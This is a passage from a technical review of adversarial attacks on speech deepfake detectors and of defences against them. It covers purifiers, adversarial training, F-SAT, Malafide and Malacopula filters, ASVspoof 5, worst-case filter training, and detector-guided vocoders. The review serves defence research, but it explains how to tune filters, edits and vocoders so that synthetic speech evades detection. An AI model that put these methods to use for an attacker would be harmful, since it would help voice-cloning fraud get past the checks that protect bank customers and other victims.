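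DEMUCS did almost nothing against the attack, like the ordinary denoiser tested on speaker verification in the 2025 study of removability. Perturbations evidently don't resemble the background noise these networks learn to remove.

DISCO did best against transferred attacks, where it recovered about half of the accuracy that the ResNet had lost. It did no harm on ordinary speech. When PGD was computed on RawNet2 itself, the detector was still wrong four times out of five, even with DISCO. None of the attacks were designed with the purifier in mind, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

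SepFormer's results suggest that purification can also erase the traces of synthesis, since the ResNet's accuracy fell 19 points on unattacked speech. But SepFormer may instead leave the traces in place and add distortions that cause errors in a detector that was not trained on them. Retraining the detector on purified speech would distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy would recover only if the traces had survived. Brusca did not retrain the detectors this way.

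The training data may explain why DISCO did less damage. Brusca trained it on both real and synthetic speech, with the unattacked version as the target in each case, so it had to learn to reproduce the traces. SepFormer was trained to produce clean natural speech, and nothing in that training rewarded keeping them. Purifiers for speaker verification aren't trained to keep the traces either. PnP-Diff, for example, learns to preserve the information the speaker verifier uses, so a defender would have to replace the verifier with the deepfake detector during training.

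A purifier that rebuilds speech with a generative model could also make real speech look synthetic. *SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses this side effect as a defence. It passes each recording through a generative network and gives a classifier both the original and the rebuilt version. Real speech should differ noticeably from its rebuilt version, because only the rebuilt one contains traces of a generator. If an attacker has already processed the recording with a generative network, both versions contain such traces and should be more alike.

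The attack in this study is also a generative network, which rewrites a synthetic recording so that detectors accept it as real. Three such networks cut the detectors' average accuracy from 95.5% to 59.8% on ASVspoof 2019 and from 99.4% to 38.5% on In-the-Wild. SHIELD reached at least 98% on every collection, including in tests with mismatched generative networks.

These figures don't apply to PGD and similar attacks, which add a small perturbation and don't leave the traces that a generator does. The attacking networks were also trained to fool ordinary detectors. An attacker who knew about SHIELD could train against it too, and a convincing test would have to include such an attack.

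### Adversarial training on several attacks

In the 2020 experiments, adversarial training worked better than smoothing and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary speech. It raised accuracy under attack from 37.1% to 98.6% for the VGG network and from 48.3% to 92.4% for SENet. The paper does not state whether the test perturbations were recomputed for the retrained networks, which would be a harder test.

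*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (Kawa, Plata and Syga, 2022) used more varied data, with fakes from over 100 generation methods. It tested three attacks at three strengths each: FGSM, an L2 version of PGD, and Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

Some attacks are much easier to learn than others, so Kawa and colleagues adjust the mixture of attacks during training. For each update, the software picks one attack, or none, at random. If the loss is high, it raises the chance of picking that attack again. Two limits stop any single attack from dominating the mixture, and another rule pulls the share of unperturbed speech towards one third.

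With this defence, LCNN's average equal error rate over the nine white-box settings fell from 78.7% to 12.5%. On ordinary speech, however, the rate rose from 2.3% to 8.8%, which means almost four times as many errors for genuine customers.

Whether this training is worth it depends on which model the attacker uses to compute the perturbations. Perturbations computed on SpecRNet, a small detector similar in size to LCNN, did considerable damage before the training, and the training reduced that damage in eight of the nine settings. Perturbations computed on RawNet3, a much larger detector that reads the waveform, did little damage before the training. Against these, the retrained LCNN did worse than the original in eight of the nine settings because it now made more errors on everything.

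The results for the undefended detectors also show why testing with one attack is not enough. RawNet3 looked fairly robust under FGSM, with an equal error rate of about 21%, but FAB raised that rate to as much as 85%.

### Twelve detectors on five collections

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compares six detectors that read the waveform with six that read spectrograms, all trained on three speech datasets and tested on five. Four of the attacks use gradients (FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool). The other four are simple operations such as pitch shifting and median filtering, so this benchmark treats filtering as an attack rather than a defence.

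PGD cut the average AUC of the waveform detectors from 0.75 to 0.09. The reported figures for spectrogram detectors under attack are less reliable, because some combinations are mathematically impossible. One detector has a reported AUC of 0.57 and a reported equal error rate of 21% on the same recordings. At that error rate, 79% of real recordings score above some threshold and 79% of synthetic ones score below it, so the AUC must be at least 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62.

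The only defence in the benchmark is adversarial training, which Uddin and colleagues applied to four of the better detectors. The table compares each detector's AUC on ordinary speech before the training with its AUC on attacked speech afterwards. WaveFake is one of the two collections not used for training.

| Detector | All collections, before | All collections, attacked, after | WaveFake, before | WaveFake, attacked, after |
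|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform detector R1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Waveform detector R5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Spectrogram detector S3 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Spectrogram detector S4 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

On average, the training brought the detectors close to their normal performance. The two spectrogram detectors lost much more performance on WaveFake, but almost none on two of the three collections used in training. Their learned robustness apparently depends partly on training on similar speech.

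The results pool all eight attacks, so good results on pitch shifting could mask a complete failure against PGD. They include no separate figures for ordinary speech after the training, where Kawa and colleagues found the main drawback. The benchmark also omits detectors built on large pre-trained networks, such as XLS-R, leaving them to future work.

### F-SAT perturbs only the high frequencies

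Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, start from the observation that good detectors rely heavily on high frequencies. They tested RawNet3 on recordings from which they had removed more and more of the low frequencies. RawNet3 continued to recognise real speech until they had removed everything below about 4 kHz, and synthetic speech until they had removed everything below about 6 kHz.

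An attacker can exploit this. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the 6 to 8 kHz band, RawNet3 detected 16.0% of synthetic recordings, down from 75.9%.

Their defence, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), aims the training perturbations at this weakness:

1. Take the STFT of a recording and split it into magnitude and phase.
2. Compute a perturbation d that raises the detector's loss, but set it to zero outside 4–8 kHz.
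3. Add it to the magnitude and leave the phase alone: X' = (|X| + d) · e^(jφ).
4. Repeat the search for a second step, then convert the result back to a waveform x'.
5. Adjust the detector's weights to lower L(x) + 0.1 · L(x'), where L(x) is the loss on the original recording.

The weight of 0.1 keeps most of the emphasis on ordinary speech. In Zhang's experiments, a higher weight reduced accuracy on ordinary recordings without reliably improving robustness.

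The training data came from DeepFakeVox-HQ, a new collection of about 1.3 million recordings. The test set has about 6,000 recordings, and the experiments used fakes from seven sources, including social media, absent from the training data. Training also included random distortions such as noise, filtering and clipping. The table gives the shares of real and of synthetic recordings classified correctly. The spectrum attacks change only the magnitude, and their results are averages over four frequency ranges.

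| Training of RawNet3 | No attack, real / synthetic | Waveform attack, real / synthetic | Spectrum attacks, real / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% / 75.9% | 97.9% / 3.5% | 80.4% / 8.3% |
| With random distortions | 97.6% / 94.7% | 74.7% / 66.1% | 63.0% / 57.3% |
| … and adversarial training on the waveform | 94.7% / 82.5% | 87.1% / 12.4% | 66.5% / 15.2% |
| … and F-SAT | 97.5% / 96.4% | 90.2% / 88.0% | 93.3% / 91.5% |

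F-SAT greatly improves robustness and, unlike the training on LCNN, does not worsen detection on ordinary speech. The random distortions account for 18.8 of the 20.5 points gained in detecting unperturbed fakes.

The comparison probably overstates the gain over ordinary adversarial training. In the third row, training against waveform attacks lowered the detector's score for catching fakes under a waveform attack from 66.1% to 12.4%. Adversarial training had worked on LCNN, VGG and SENet, so something probably went wrong with this version.

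The attacks behind these figures were also weak. They took only two steps of 0.00004 each, which can't even reach the limit of 0.0001 per sample. That limit is itself a twentieth of the 0.002 common in speaker recognition. Zhang and colleagues also ran five steps, with these results for the last and the second row of the previous table:

| Attack | F-SAT, 2 steps, real / synthetic | F-SAT, 5 steps, real / synthetic | Random distortions only, 5 steps, real / synthetic |
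|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, 6–8 kHz | 96.5% / 95.6% | 95.7% / 95.3% | 70.6% / 65.6% |
| Spectrum, 4–8 kHz | 96.7% / 94.6% | 96.2% / 93.4% | 35.4% / 36.3% |
| Spectrum, 2–8 kHz | 93.1% / 89.5% | 83.5% / 82.6% | 12.9% / 22.9% |
| Spectrum, 0–8 kHz | 87.0% / 86.3% | 63.8% / 69.4% | 7.5% / 14.9% |
| Waveform | 90.2% / 88.0% | 66.7% / 80.9% | 34.4% / 42.4% |

F-SAT resists attacks very well when they stay inside the frequency band used in training. When the attacker can also change lower frequencies, accuracy falls to between 60% and 70%, and more attack steps would probably reduce it further. The averages in the first table look better partly because two of the four ranges lie entirely inside the trained band. The study doesn't test an attack confined to frequencies below 4 kHz, which an attacker who knew about F-SAT would naturally try.

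Keeping a detector's exact weights secret is also not a reliable defence. Ordinary RawNet3 caught only 8.1% of the fakes when the perturbations were computed on another copy with different weights. Brusca found much weaker transfer between two copies of RawNet2, with balanced accuracy falling only from 82.0% to 72.7%, so a defender has to measure transfer for each detector.

### Keep the band or remove it

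Filtering and F-SAT address the same weakness. A low-pass filter removes the high band, including any traces of synthesis there, while F-SAT keeps the band and trains the detector to classify speech correctly even when an attacker has altered that band.

Zhang and colleagues reject the filter, arguing that low frequencies alone don't hold enough information to train an effective detector. This is true for generators that leave their traces mainly in the highest frequencies, but not as a general rule. Detectors retrained on low frequencies did well on telephone speech and on some generators, and Zhang's team reports no such retraining.

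A detector trained with F-SAT still depends on high frequencies. Of 24 kinds of distortion, down-sampling a recording and converting it back, which removes high frequencies and adds false ones, did the most harm. Low-pass filtering was also among the worst, while MP3 and AAC compression changed average accuracy by less than half a point. A defender who uses F-SAT should therefore not add a low-pass filter in front of the detector.

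The training takes eight days on one data-centre graphics card, compared with two days for ordinary training.

### Perturb the upper mel bands instead

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, apply the same idea to a detector built on the Whisper speech recogniser. Whisper takes 80 mel bands as input, and their method, Mel-BAP, directly perturbs bands 60 to 80, which cover roughly 4 to 8 kHz. Because Mel-BAP doesn't rebuild a waveform, each step takes less computation than in F-SAT, although five steps still more than double the training time.

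The choice of band made a small difference on ordinary speech. On fakes from commercial generators not in the training data, the equal error rate was 1.19% without perturbations, 0.91% with perturbations at 4–8 kHz, 1.15% with the full range and 1.28% with 0–4 kHz. Cui and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

The attack experiments used a complete system that combines Mel-BAP with a module that compresses Whisper's internal representation by an amount that varies between recordings. The table gives equal error rates.

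| Attack | Limit | Ordinary Whisper detector | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| PGD | 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.0 (L2) | 15.85% | 5.24% |
| Adaptive PGD, 0–4 kHz only | 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The adaptive attacker knows which frequency band the training protected and puts the whole perturbation below it. The F-SAT study left this attack untested. The system does fairly well against it, with about a third of the ordinary detector's error rate.

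The adaptive attack also had a limit two and a half times as large, so the rise from 3.81% to 7.93% does not show that the lower band is weaker. The ordinary detector's error rate nearly doubled too. The system's advantage was about the same in both tests, although the training never perturbed frequencies below 4 kHz. Some of the protection must therefore come from something broader than exposure to high-frequency perturbations. It could come from the compression module, which Cui and colleagues did not test separately under attack.

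The limits are also very small. They apply to the mel features, not to waveform samples, so the 0.002 here is not comparable to the 0.002 per sample used elsewhere. With Whisper's standard scaling, one unit corresponds to 40 dB, so a limit of 0.005 lets the attacker change each band by only 0.2 dB. An attacker who only needs the speech to sound natural can make much larger changes.

The adaptive attack was also restricted to frequencies below 4 kHz. A full-range attack with the same limit of 0.005 could make all the same changes and others above 4 kHz, so it should do at least as much damage. A defender who wants to use F-SAT or Mel-BAP should compute perturbations on the waveform, start at 0.002 per sample, and run the attack three times with the same limit, once below 4 kHz, once above 4 kHz and once over the full range.

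## Prepare a deepfake detector for attacks that add no noise

The defences so far are designed for an attacker who adds noise to a finished recording. But someone making a deepfake can also change its spectrum, speed or pitch, or change how the program generates the speech.

The usual limits on perturbation size are a poor measure of how noticeable such changes are. Turning a whole recording up by 1 dB changes every sample by about 12% of its value, yet few listeners would notice. Treated as a perturbation, this change has an SNR of about 18 dB, which means it has fifteen times the power of a perturbation at 30 dB. Adversarial training limited to perturbations with an SNR of at least 30 dB therefore excludes even this mild change.

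A low-pass filter in front of the detector doesn't help either. If the attacker has filtered the speech, the two filters give the same result in either order, so the attacker's changes below the cutoff remain. An alarm like MEH-FEST looks for noise in the pauses, but a filter mostly rescales existing sound, so it adds little noise for the alarm to detect. Some purifiers use noise to mask a faint added perturbation, but a filtering attack doesn't add one.

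### Ordinary edits

Some edits fool detectors even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 ordinary edits with random settings to real and synthetic speech, and tested six open-source and three commercial detectors.

Low-pass filtering with a cutoff between 300 and 3,000 Hz rarely hid a fake. On recordings from ASVspoof 2019, the open-source detectors still caught 87% to 100% of the filtered fakes. Filtering reduced accuracy more on real speech. A detector built on Whisper accepted 92% of the real recordings before filtering and 36% afterwards, and one commercial detector fell from 95% to 54%. A defender who puts a low-pass filter in front of an unprepared detector therefore risks rejecting genuine customers.

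High-pass filtering with a cutoff between 2 and 4 kHz hid many more fakes. RawNet2's detection rate fell from 93% to 18%, and a commercial detector's rate on a newer multilingual collection fell from 94% to 13%. The filtered speech sounds thin, but Müller and colleagues point out that poor sound can make a supposed phone intercept or secret recording more believable.

They then used edited speech to retrain a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, the design behind XLS-R. The table gives the detector's accuracy on ASVspoof 2019, averaged over five training runs.

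| Edit in the test | No retraining | Retrained on that edit | Retrained on all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – | 99.1% |
| Low-pass filter | 89.8% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| High-pass filter | 50.8% | 87.1% | 85.7% |
| Random equaliser | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| MP3 compression | 90.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| White noise | 74.7% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Echo | 59.9% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| Pitch shift | 55.0% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
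| Time stretch | 51.5% | 85.2% | 84.5% |

Retraining on all the edits raised average accuracy from 82.0% to 94.9% and barely reduced accuracy on unedited speech. Retraining on a selection of nine edits did nearly as well, because training on some edits also protects against others. For example, training on time-stretched speech helped against pitch shifts slightly more than training on pitch shifts did. But training on white noise was a poor substitute for training on filters, as it raised accuracy by only 1.7 points against low-pass filtering and 8.8 against high-pass filtering.

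The random equaliser, which raised or lowered up to ten frequency bands by 4 to 15 dB, barely affected the detector. That result is misleading because an attacker with a copy of the detector can choose the bands deliberately.

### Malafide tunes one filter for every fake

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, let the attacker search for the most harmful filter. A filter turns the recording x into

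y(n) = Σ m(k) · x(n − k), summed over the L weights m(k).

The attacker collects fakes from one speech generator and adjusts the filter's weights by gradient ascent to push the detector's scores as far towards "real" as possible. The weights start as small random numbers, except for the middle one, which the attack resets to 1 after every step to keep the original speech in the output. A longer filter allows finer changes to the spectrum but adds audible reverberation.

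To make an additive attack on four seconds of audio, an attacker has to set 64,000 numbers and start again for the next recording. With Malafide, the attacker sets 65 to 4,097 numbers once, and the resulting filter works on any new sentence from the same generator, even during a live call.

A filter tuned on RawNet2 and one generator, A10, weakened the speech around 450 Hz, 900 Hz, 1.3 kHz, 4 kHz and 8 kHz, presumably where RawNet2 detects that generator's traces. The lowest three are well below any cutoff a low-pass defence would use.

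The table gives equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019 for the most harmful filter length in each case. Panariello and colleagues tuned the filters on half of the test recordings and tested them on the other half. AASIST is a widely used detector that takes the waveform as input.

| Detector under attack | No filter | Filter tuned on AASIST | Filter tuned on RawNet2 | Filter tuned on XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
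| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 23.9% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| XLS-R | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 12.3% |

The filters transfer well to RawNet2 and poorly to the other two detectors. RawNet2 did worse with a filter tuned on AASIST than with one tuned on RawNet2 itself, a sign that the tuning on RawNet2 had not found the strongest attack. The true worst case for RawNet2 is therefore above 22%.

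If the system includes a speaker verifier, the fake must also still sound like the victim. A filter of 257 weights raised the equal error rate of a combined verifier and detector from 1.2% to 11.2% when the detector was AASIST, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% when it was XLS-R. Panariello and colleagues suggest that fooling XLS-R takes so much distortion that the verifier no longer recognises the voice.

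A defender could subtract each feature's average over the recording, as the speaker recogniser in the 2022 comparison does. This might cancel much of Malafide's effect, at least if the filter is shorter than an STFT frame, but it would also remove any trace of synthesis in the average spectrum. The defender would therefore have to retrain the detector and measure how much accuracy it loses.

### Filter attacks in ASVspoof 5

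The ASVspoof 5 collection was the first in its series to include adversarial attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 attacks in the collection's evaluation set, seven of them adversarial. Of those seven, three use Malafide, three use a related method called Malacopula, and one uses both.

Malacopula targets the speaker verifier instead of the detector. It sends the speech through several parallel branches, raises the samples in branch k to the power k, filters each branch and sums the results. The powers create new frequencies, which a plain filter cannot do. The attacker tunes the branches separately for each victim to move the fake's speaker embedding closer to the victim's.

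The table shows equal error rates for uncompressed recordings before and after the extra processing. The detector is a baseline AASIST, the design the organisers used to tune Malafide. A higher rate for the verifier means it accepts more fakes as the victim's voice.

| Speech generator | Added attack | Detector | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | Malafide | 8.3% → 52.2% | 37.4% → 22.0% |
| A09 | Malafide | 7.1% → 30.0% | 17.0% → 13.3% |
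| A12 | Malafide | 78.9% → 30.7% | 37.1% → 27.2% |
| A22 | Malacopula | 8.1% → 24.1% | 13.7% → 28.4% |
| A26 | Malacopula | 20.0% → 22.9% | 6.0% → 23.4% |
| A25 | Malacopula | 9.8% → 16.0% | 3.5% → 17.0% |
| A17 | Both | 8.3% → 43.8% | 37.4% → 33.4% |

(The unfiltered figures for A09 and A12 come from the development set, which has different speakers.)

Malafide made fakes from A17 and A09 much harder to detect but less convincing as copies of the victim. It made fakes from A12 easier to detect. A12 joins pieces of the victim's real recordings, and AASIST already missed most of its fakes without Malafide. Wang and colleagues conclude that Malacopula alone generally does not make detection harder. Their overall figures, which include compressed speech, support this, but on uncompressed speech Malacopula raised AASIST's error rate for all three generators.

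These filters make speech sound bad, so a defender can check for poor speech quality. The organisers ran a network that estimates speech quality and used its score as a detection score. On uncompressed recordings, this separated the seven adversarial attacks from real speech with equal error rates of 0.03% to 2.5%, compared with 23.0% for unfiltered A17. Compression makes real speech sound worse too, and with it the rate for A23, the filtered version of A09, rose to 16.0%. An attacker who knew about the quality check could also include it in the search.

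In a separate paper on the challenge results, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that many of the 53 teams did well overall but that performance degraded under the adversarial attacks. Detectors have improved since. According to the vendor's paper *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), its detector has an equal error rate of 0.14% on the evaluation set and catches both kinds of filter. The organisers tuned those filters on other models, so the result shows only that the detector resists transferred filters. A filter tuned on the detector itself could do far more damage.

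### Training against the worst filters

In *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, Alavi (2026) tuned filters directly against an XLS-R detector with an AASIST back end. Applying a single filter to every fake raised the detector's equal error rate from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019, and from 11.0% to 37.2% on the real-world recordings of In-the-Wild.

Alavi's defence is a form of adversarial training in which filters take the place of added noise. Every filter in training has the form

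h = δ + v, with v = 0 at the centre and Σ v(k)² ≤ ε.

δ is the filter that passes speech through unchanged, v is the change to that filter, and ε limits the energy of v. For a sound with equal energy at all frequencies, ε = 0.25 corresponds to an SNR of 6 dB and ε = 1 to 0 dB. Additive training normally allows only much smaller changes.

The software keeps a bank of eight such filters, each with 257 weights, and trains as follows:

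1. Pass each recording through a randomly chosen filter from the bank, and train the detector on both the original and the filtered version.
2. Penalise the detector if its internal representations of the two versions point in different directions.
3. Update the filters to make the detector's errors worse. Four of them learn only from fake speech and push it towards "real", while the other four learn only from real speech and push it towards "fake".
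4. Scale back any filter that exceeds the limit, and occasionally restart one at random to keep the bank varied.

Every filter processes both real and fake speech, so the detector can't learn to classify speech by which filter was applied. The filters reuse gradients already computed to train the detector. An epoch took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters and 4.4 for standard training.

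To isolate the benefit of searching for bad filters, the control group trains in the same way but with a new random filter for every recording, scaled to exactly the energy limit.

### One failed study and one successful one

Alavi preregistered two comparisons, recording the hypothesis, data and statistical test in time-stamped files before any test results existed. Both comparisons used the penalty in step 2.

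In Alavi's first comparison, worst-case filters did worse than random ones. Each used the energy limit that had worked best in validation, 4 for the worst-case filters and 1 for the random ones. The equal error rate, averaged over tests on an attack, telephone speech, unfamiliar codecs and the In-the-Wild dataset, was 6.8% with worst-case filters and 5.9% with random ones. On the attack alone, the two rates were almost equal. The results suggested that a limit of 4 was too high. Validation may have favored it because the validation attack used the same speech generators as the training data.

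For the second comparison, Alavi gave both methods the same limits, 0.25 and 1, and trained five more models of each kind. The new test used Malafide tuned on each detector with In-the-Wild recordings. The equal error rate was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones. Worst-case filters did better in nine of ten training runs, and in all five of the new ones. Alavi fixed the new test in advance, so this is much stronger evidence than a favourable result picked out of the first study.

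The next table adds the standard detector and adversarial training on additive noise. It covers only the first five runs, so the worst-case figure under attack is 27.8% instead of 28.7%.

| Training | In-the-Wild | In-the-Wild, attacked | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 37.2% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| Random filters | 13.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Worst-case filters | 13.1% | 27.8% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
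| Additive noise | 11.5% | 44.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Training on additive noise helped the detector resist filters on ASVspoof 2019, which resembles the training data, but on real-world recordings it left the detector more vulnerable to filters than standard training did. Alavi tried only one untuned version, with a single attack step at an SNR of 30 dB, so a better version might avoid this. Still, a defender who tested only on ASVspoof 2019 would have concluded that noise training protects against filters.

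Worst-case training tripled errors on ordinary speech in ASVspoof 2019 and raised them by about a fifth in In-the-Wild. Under attack, it outperformed the standard detector in four of five runs, which could be chance (p = 0.13), so this advantage is less certain than its advantage over random filters.

A detector could also pass this test by calling all filtered speech fake, because Malafide filters only the fakes. Alavi therefore applied the attack's filter to the real speech too. The equal error rates were then 24.7% after training with worst-case filters and 25.5% after training with random ones. The detector trained with worst-case filters evidently doesn't reject everything filtered, but it lost nearly all of its advantage over the other. This is probably because the filter shifts the scores of both real and fake speech towards "real", and worst-case training mainly reduces that shift.

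The attack was still improving when it stopped at 1,500 steps. In two runs with 4,500 steps, the error rate rose from 32.3% to 36.1% with worst-case filters and from 38.8% to 41.8% with random ones. The error rate is still lower with worst-case filters, but a detector that is wrong this often under attack is not protected in practice.

### Choose the checkpoint on unfamiliar generators

Training produces a new version of the detector after every epoch, and engineers usually keep the one with the fewest errors on validation data. In Alavi's main experiments, the validation fakes came from the same generators as the training fakes.

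Afterwards, Alavi tried another rule on the ASVspoof 5 development set. This rule also counted errors on speech from four generators absent from training, without an attack and under a short, 200-step Malafide attack. The table gives equal error rates on four other generators, averaged over three runs, with the filters' energy limited to 1.

| Training | Usual rule, no attack | Usual rule, attacked | New rule, no attack | New rule, attacked |
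|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 47.4% | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| Random filters | 13.3% | 33.7% | 9.3% | 25.2% |
| Worst-case filters | 13.0% | 31.7% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Additive noise | 14.8% | 33.7% | 7.4% | 22.5% |

With the new rule, the standard detector was about as robust as the one trained on worst-case filters and made half as many errors on ordinary speech. The rule chose earlier versions, after 1.6 epochs on average instead of 7.1. Longer training probably makes the detector rely more on traces of the generators it has seen, which a filter can hide.

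This result is less certain than that of the second preregistered study. It comes from three runs on one collection, which supplied the recordings for both choosing and testing the version, and Alavi has not yet repeated it on In-the-Wild. But the method takes very little effort to try, so a defender should save the model after every epoch and compare the versions on unfamiliar generators, with and without a short filter attack, before attempting worst-case training.

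### Attacks built into the generator

An attacker can also teach the generator itself to avoid detection. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, retrained a speech generator's vocoder. They minimised

L_vocoder + 0.05 · L_detector,

where L_vocoder is the vocoder's usual loss and L_detector is high when a frozen detector recognises the output as fake. No original recording exists for a purifier to restore, and generation takes no longer than before.

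Training the attack against RawNet2 raised RawNet2's equal error rate from 5.8% to 39.1%. The rate for AASIST, which was not used in the training, rose from 0.9% to 21.1%. Twenty expert listeners also found the speech more realistic after the training than before, so a quality check that catches Malafide may not catch this attack.

The experiment used one speech generator and three detectors trained on fakes from the original vocoder. Cui and colleagues did not test a vocoder with the same amount of extra training but no detector loss, so some of the effect may come from the extra training alone. Either way, a defender would need to train the detector on fakes from such vocoders.

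*FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) varies what the voice says and how it says it, without changing the generator. A language model was given the detector's scores for earlier attempts and prompted to write new sentences and choose settings such as speed and style. If the new recording was too similar to an earlier one, the software prompted the model to vary the text. The attacker needs access to the detector's scores but not to gradients.

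One detector missed 2.2% of speech from the generator xTTS-v2 when the attacker had no feedback and 96.3% when the attacker had it. Another detector missed only about 4% either way, so the method does not always work. Recordings found by attacking one detector usually fooled others more often than ordinary synthetic speech did. The bank in the earlier example could therefore stop the direct search by withholding scores, but this would not stop an attacker who practises on a public detector.

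The same search can supply training data. Dehdashtian and colleagues used it to collect speech from the generator VITS that fooled the detector RawNetLite, then fine-tuned RawNetLite on that speech. Its error rate on new VITS speech fell from 49.6% to 8.2%, compared with 29.6% after fine-tuning on ordinary VITS speech. The error rate of another detector, AASIST, fell from 15.2% to 0.2% with the same data. The test used ordinary VITS speech, so the defender still has to rerun the search on the fine-tuned detector to find out whether it resists the attack.
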